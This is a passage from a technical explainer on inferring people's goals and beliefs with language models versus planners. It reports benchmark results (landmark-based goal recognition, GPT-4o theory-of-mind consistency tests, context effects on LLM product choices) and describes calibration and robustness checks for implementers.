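A planner also lacks some of the knowledge in a language model. It can't predict that people will look for cupcakes in the fridge before the washing machine unless the prior over Emily's beliefs includes this. It might be sensible to use the language model for that prior and the planner for the action likelihoods. Either way, the method still assumes that the agent is rational, and good agreement with human observers can't test that assumption.

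### Goal recognition without a planner

Gemini 2.0 Flash was a small model, so stronger ones might not fail without a planner. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on planning problems written in PDDL, the formal language used in PDDL-MIND. The problems involved stacking blocks, moving around a campus, delivering packages and operating dock robots. Each prompt contained the rules, the starting state, some of the agent's actions and an average of about 14 candidate goals. The model had to give each goal a probability and return the most probable goal or goals.

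A conventional program, used for comparison, scores each goal by the share of its landmarks that have already occurred. Landmarks are actions that every plan for the goal must include. A goal with 16 landmarks, 4 of which appear in the observations, scores 0.25.

This table shows how often the returned set included the true goal, as a percentage:

| Share of actions shown | Landmarks | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-5.4 | GPT-4o |
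|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.8 | 67.3 | 47.3 | 44.3 |
| 30% | 59.4 | 68.5 | 37.1 | 31.9 |
| 50% | 69.0 | 76.7 | 45.5 | 36.4 |
| 70% | 87.4 | 85.5 | 55.0 | 37.5 |
| 100% | 98.8 | 96.9 | 78.5 | 44.8 |

GPT-4o did no better with the whole plan than with a tenth of it. GPT-5.4 improved overall but got worse between 10% and 30% of the plan, because it narrowed its list of goals faster than it became more accurate. It returned 4.6 goals on average at 10%, which gave it several chances to include the right one, but only 2.0 at 30%. GPT-OSS's lead over landmarks at 10% also came from returning more goals, 4.9 compared with 1.3 for landmarks. A fourth model, the 9-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5, often returned nothing usable.

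When the model is given every action, it can identify the goal without a theory of the agent, by applying the actions one by one and checking which goal is true at the end. GPT-5.4's errors in this setting came from losing track of the state, and in one case it got a stack of ten blocks entirely wrong. GPT-4o's explanations often contradicted its scores, and it tended to favour the first goal on the list.

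The results probably understate what current models can do. The prompt did not mention that actions might be missing, so some models mistook an intermediate state for the final one or treated the sequence as impossible. It also required the scores before the explanation. GPT-OSS generated roughly 7,000 to 11,000 tokens per problem and GPT-5.4 only about 1,200, which suggests that GPT-5.4 did much less reasoning and may explain why a small open model beat it. Even so, the landmark program took a few seconds on an ordinary processor and was nearly perfect with full observations, so there is little reason to use a language model for this step when a formal description exists.

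### Whether predictions and inferences fit together

Bayesian inverse planning uses the same policy to predict actions and to explain them. If a language model had such a policy, its direct answers about someone's goal would match the answers computed from its action predictions. Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) tested this in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* with a character called Jason, who stands next to a closed box, about 50 steps from a covered basket. Each container holds apples, oranges or both. Jason has beliefs about the contents and likes or dislikes each fruit.

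The test covered all 243 combinations of beliefs, desires and true contents, and used GPT-4o's next-token probabilities for "box" and "basket" as its predictions. The predictions agreed more closely with a rule-based model that combined beliefs, desires and costs than with versions that left one of these out. This is encouraging, though always answering "box" would be right 85% of the time.

They then changed the story but kept its structure. Jason is at a film festival and can see one film in 5 minutes or another in 90, and film genres replace the fruit. If one abstract model produced the answers, the two stories should give matching results. GPT-4o's action predictions correlated at only 0.48 across the stories. Its inferences correlated at 0.78 for beliefs, 0.18 for desires, and 0.39 for both jointly.

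A coherent observer could reasonably show some mismatch in action predictions between the two stories, because an 85-minute wait may put people off more than a walk across a room. The last test avoids this problem because it stays within one story. Muchovej and colleagues applied Bayes' rule to GPT-4o's action predictions and compared the resulting posteriors with its direct inferences. They also ran a more lenient test, in which they gave each inferred belief or desire back to GPT-4o and checked whether it then predicted the action that the belief or desire was meant to explain. GPT-4o fell short of the consistency expected of a single causal model on both tests, in both stories.

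They conclude that GPT-4o lacks a theory of mind. Someone choosing a method needs only the narrower conclusion that asking a model for a posterior and computing one from its action probabilities are different measurements. Evidence that one works doesn't show that the other does.

The test used the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, which is an old model. Researchers have mostly tested newer models on related but different questions. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a survey from October 2026, concludes that frontier models match people on many theory-of-mind tests but are still brittle when the format changes, and that they don't always act in line with their own predictions about others. GPT-5.4 also failed to beat chance on the household goal questions, which suggests that explaining actions is still hard for it. Repeating the full test on a current model would be cheap, since each story needs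 fewer than 500 short prompts.

### Checks an implementer can run

One check is to measure how much the log ratio varies across perhaps eight versions of each prompt. The versions differ in the phrasing of the goal, the order of the objects and any details that shouldn't matter, but each version is identical across hypotheses apart from the goal or belief. If the log ratio changes sign between versions, the evidence is too weak to say which hypothesis is better supported. Otherwise, the log ratios can be averaged, though this won't remove an error that all the versions share.

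Newer models need this check too. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek v4 Pro, on choices between standard and premium products. Describing the purchase as a treat after a small reward, instead of an ordinary purchase, raised the rate of premium choices by 248%. People also respond to context, so a shift is not in itself a mistake. But in the ten models that allowed a closer analysis, only 26% of model-cue combinations showed the changes in both price and quality sensitivity that a theory of human choice predicts. Larger models and step-by-step reasoning did not reliably reduce the effect of context.

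The language model's action probabilities can be checked against a planner's on cases small enough to solve exactly, such as a kitchen with three containers and two possible goals. The test cases should include a detour to fetch a tool, a walk past a visible object and a door closed on something useful, with the log ratios compared at each step. The planner can also be wrong about people, so each disagreement has to be examined. If the language model makes closing the door on the wanted apple as likely as taking it, the language model is wrong. If it gives a higher probability to Emily trying the fridge before the washing machine and the planner doesn't, the planner is probably missing something.

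A check of the action probabilities should measure calibration as well as accuracy. For people whose goals and beliefs are on record, an evaluator can group possible actions by the probability the model assigned to them. About 20% of the actions assigned a probability of 20% should have happened. Rare actions need a separate check, because predicting 0.01 instead of 0.03 hardly shows on a graph but changes a likelihood ratio by a factor of 3.

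The posteriors need the same treatment. If answers with a posterior of 95% are right only 80% of the time, multiplying the log odds by about 0.47 lowers that 95% to 80%. The factor should be fitted on one set of cases and tested on another. With 100 cases, a measured accuracy of 80% could be off by 8 points, so small corrections aren't worth making. Posteriors can also be too low. BIP-ALM with LLaMA 2 answered 77% of questions correctly, so it was underconfident if its two published posteriors, 0.65 and 0.57, are typical.

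**Adding "something else" as a candidate allows for the possibility that all the others are wrong.** In the earlier example where Emily opened the fridge for milk, the cupcake had a posterior of 99% with a likelihood of only 0.02, because the wine glass's likelihood was even lower. If "something else" has a prior of 0.1 and makes all ten available actions equally likely, its posterior is 52%, and the cupcake's falls to 47%.

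Over a long sequence, a model of random behaviour represents an unlisted goal poorly, because someone with an unlisted goal, such as getting milk, still acts sensibly. After enough steps, a wrong hypothesis that happens to predict some of her actions will score higher than the random model. A better alternative is to average the likelihoods over many other goals, such as one for each object in the kitchen. If that average is higher than the likelihood under every listed hypothesis, the observer should write new hypotheses before acting on the old ones.
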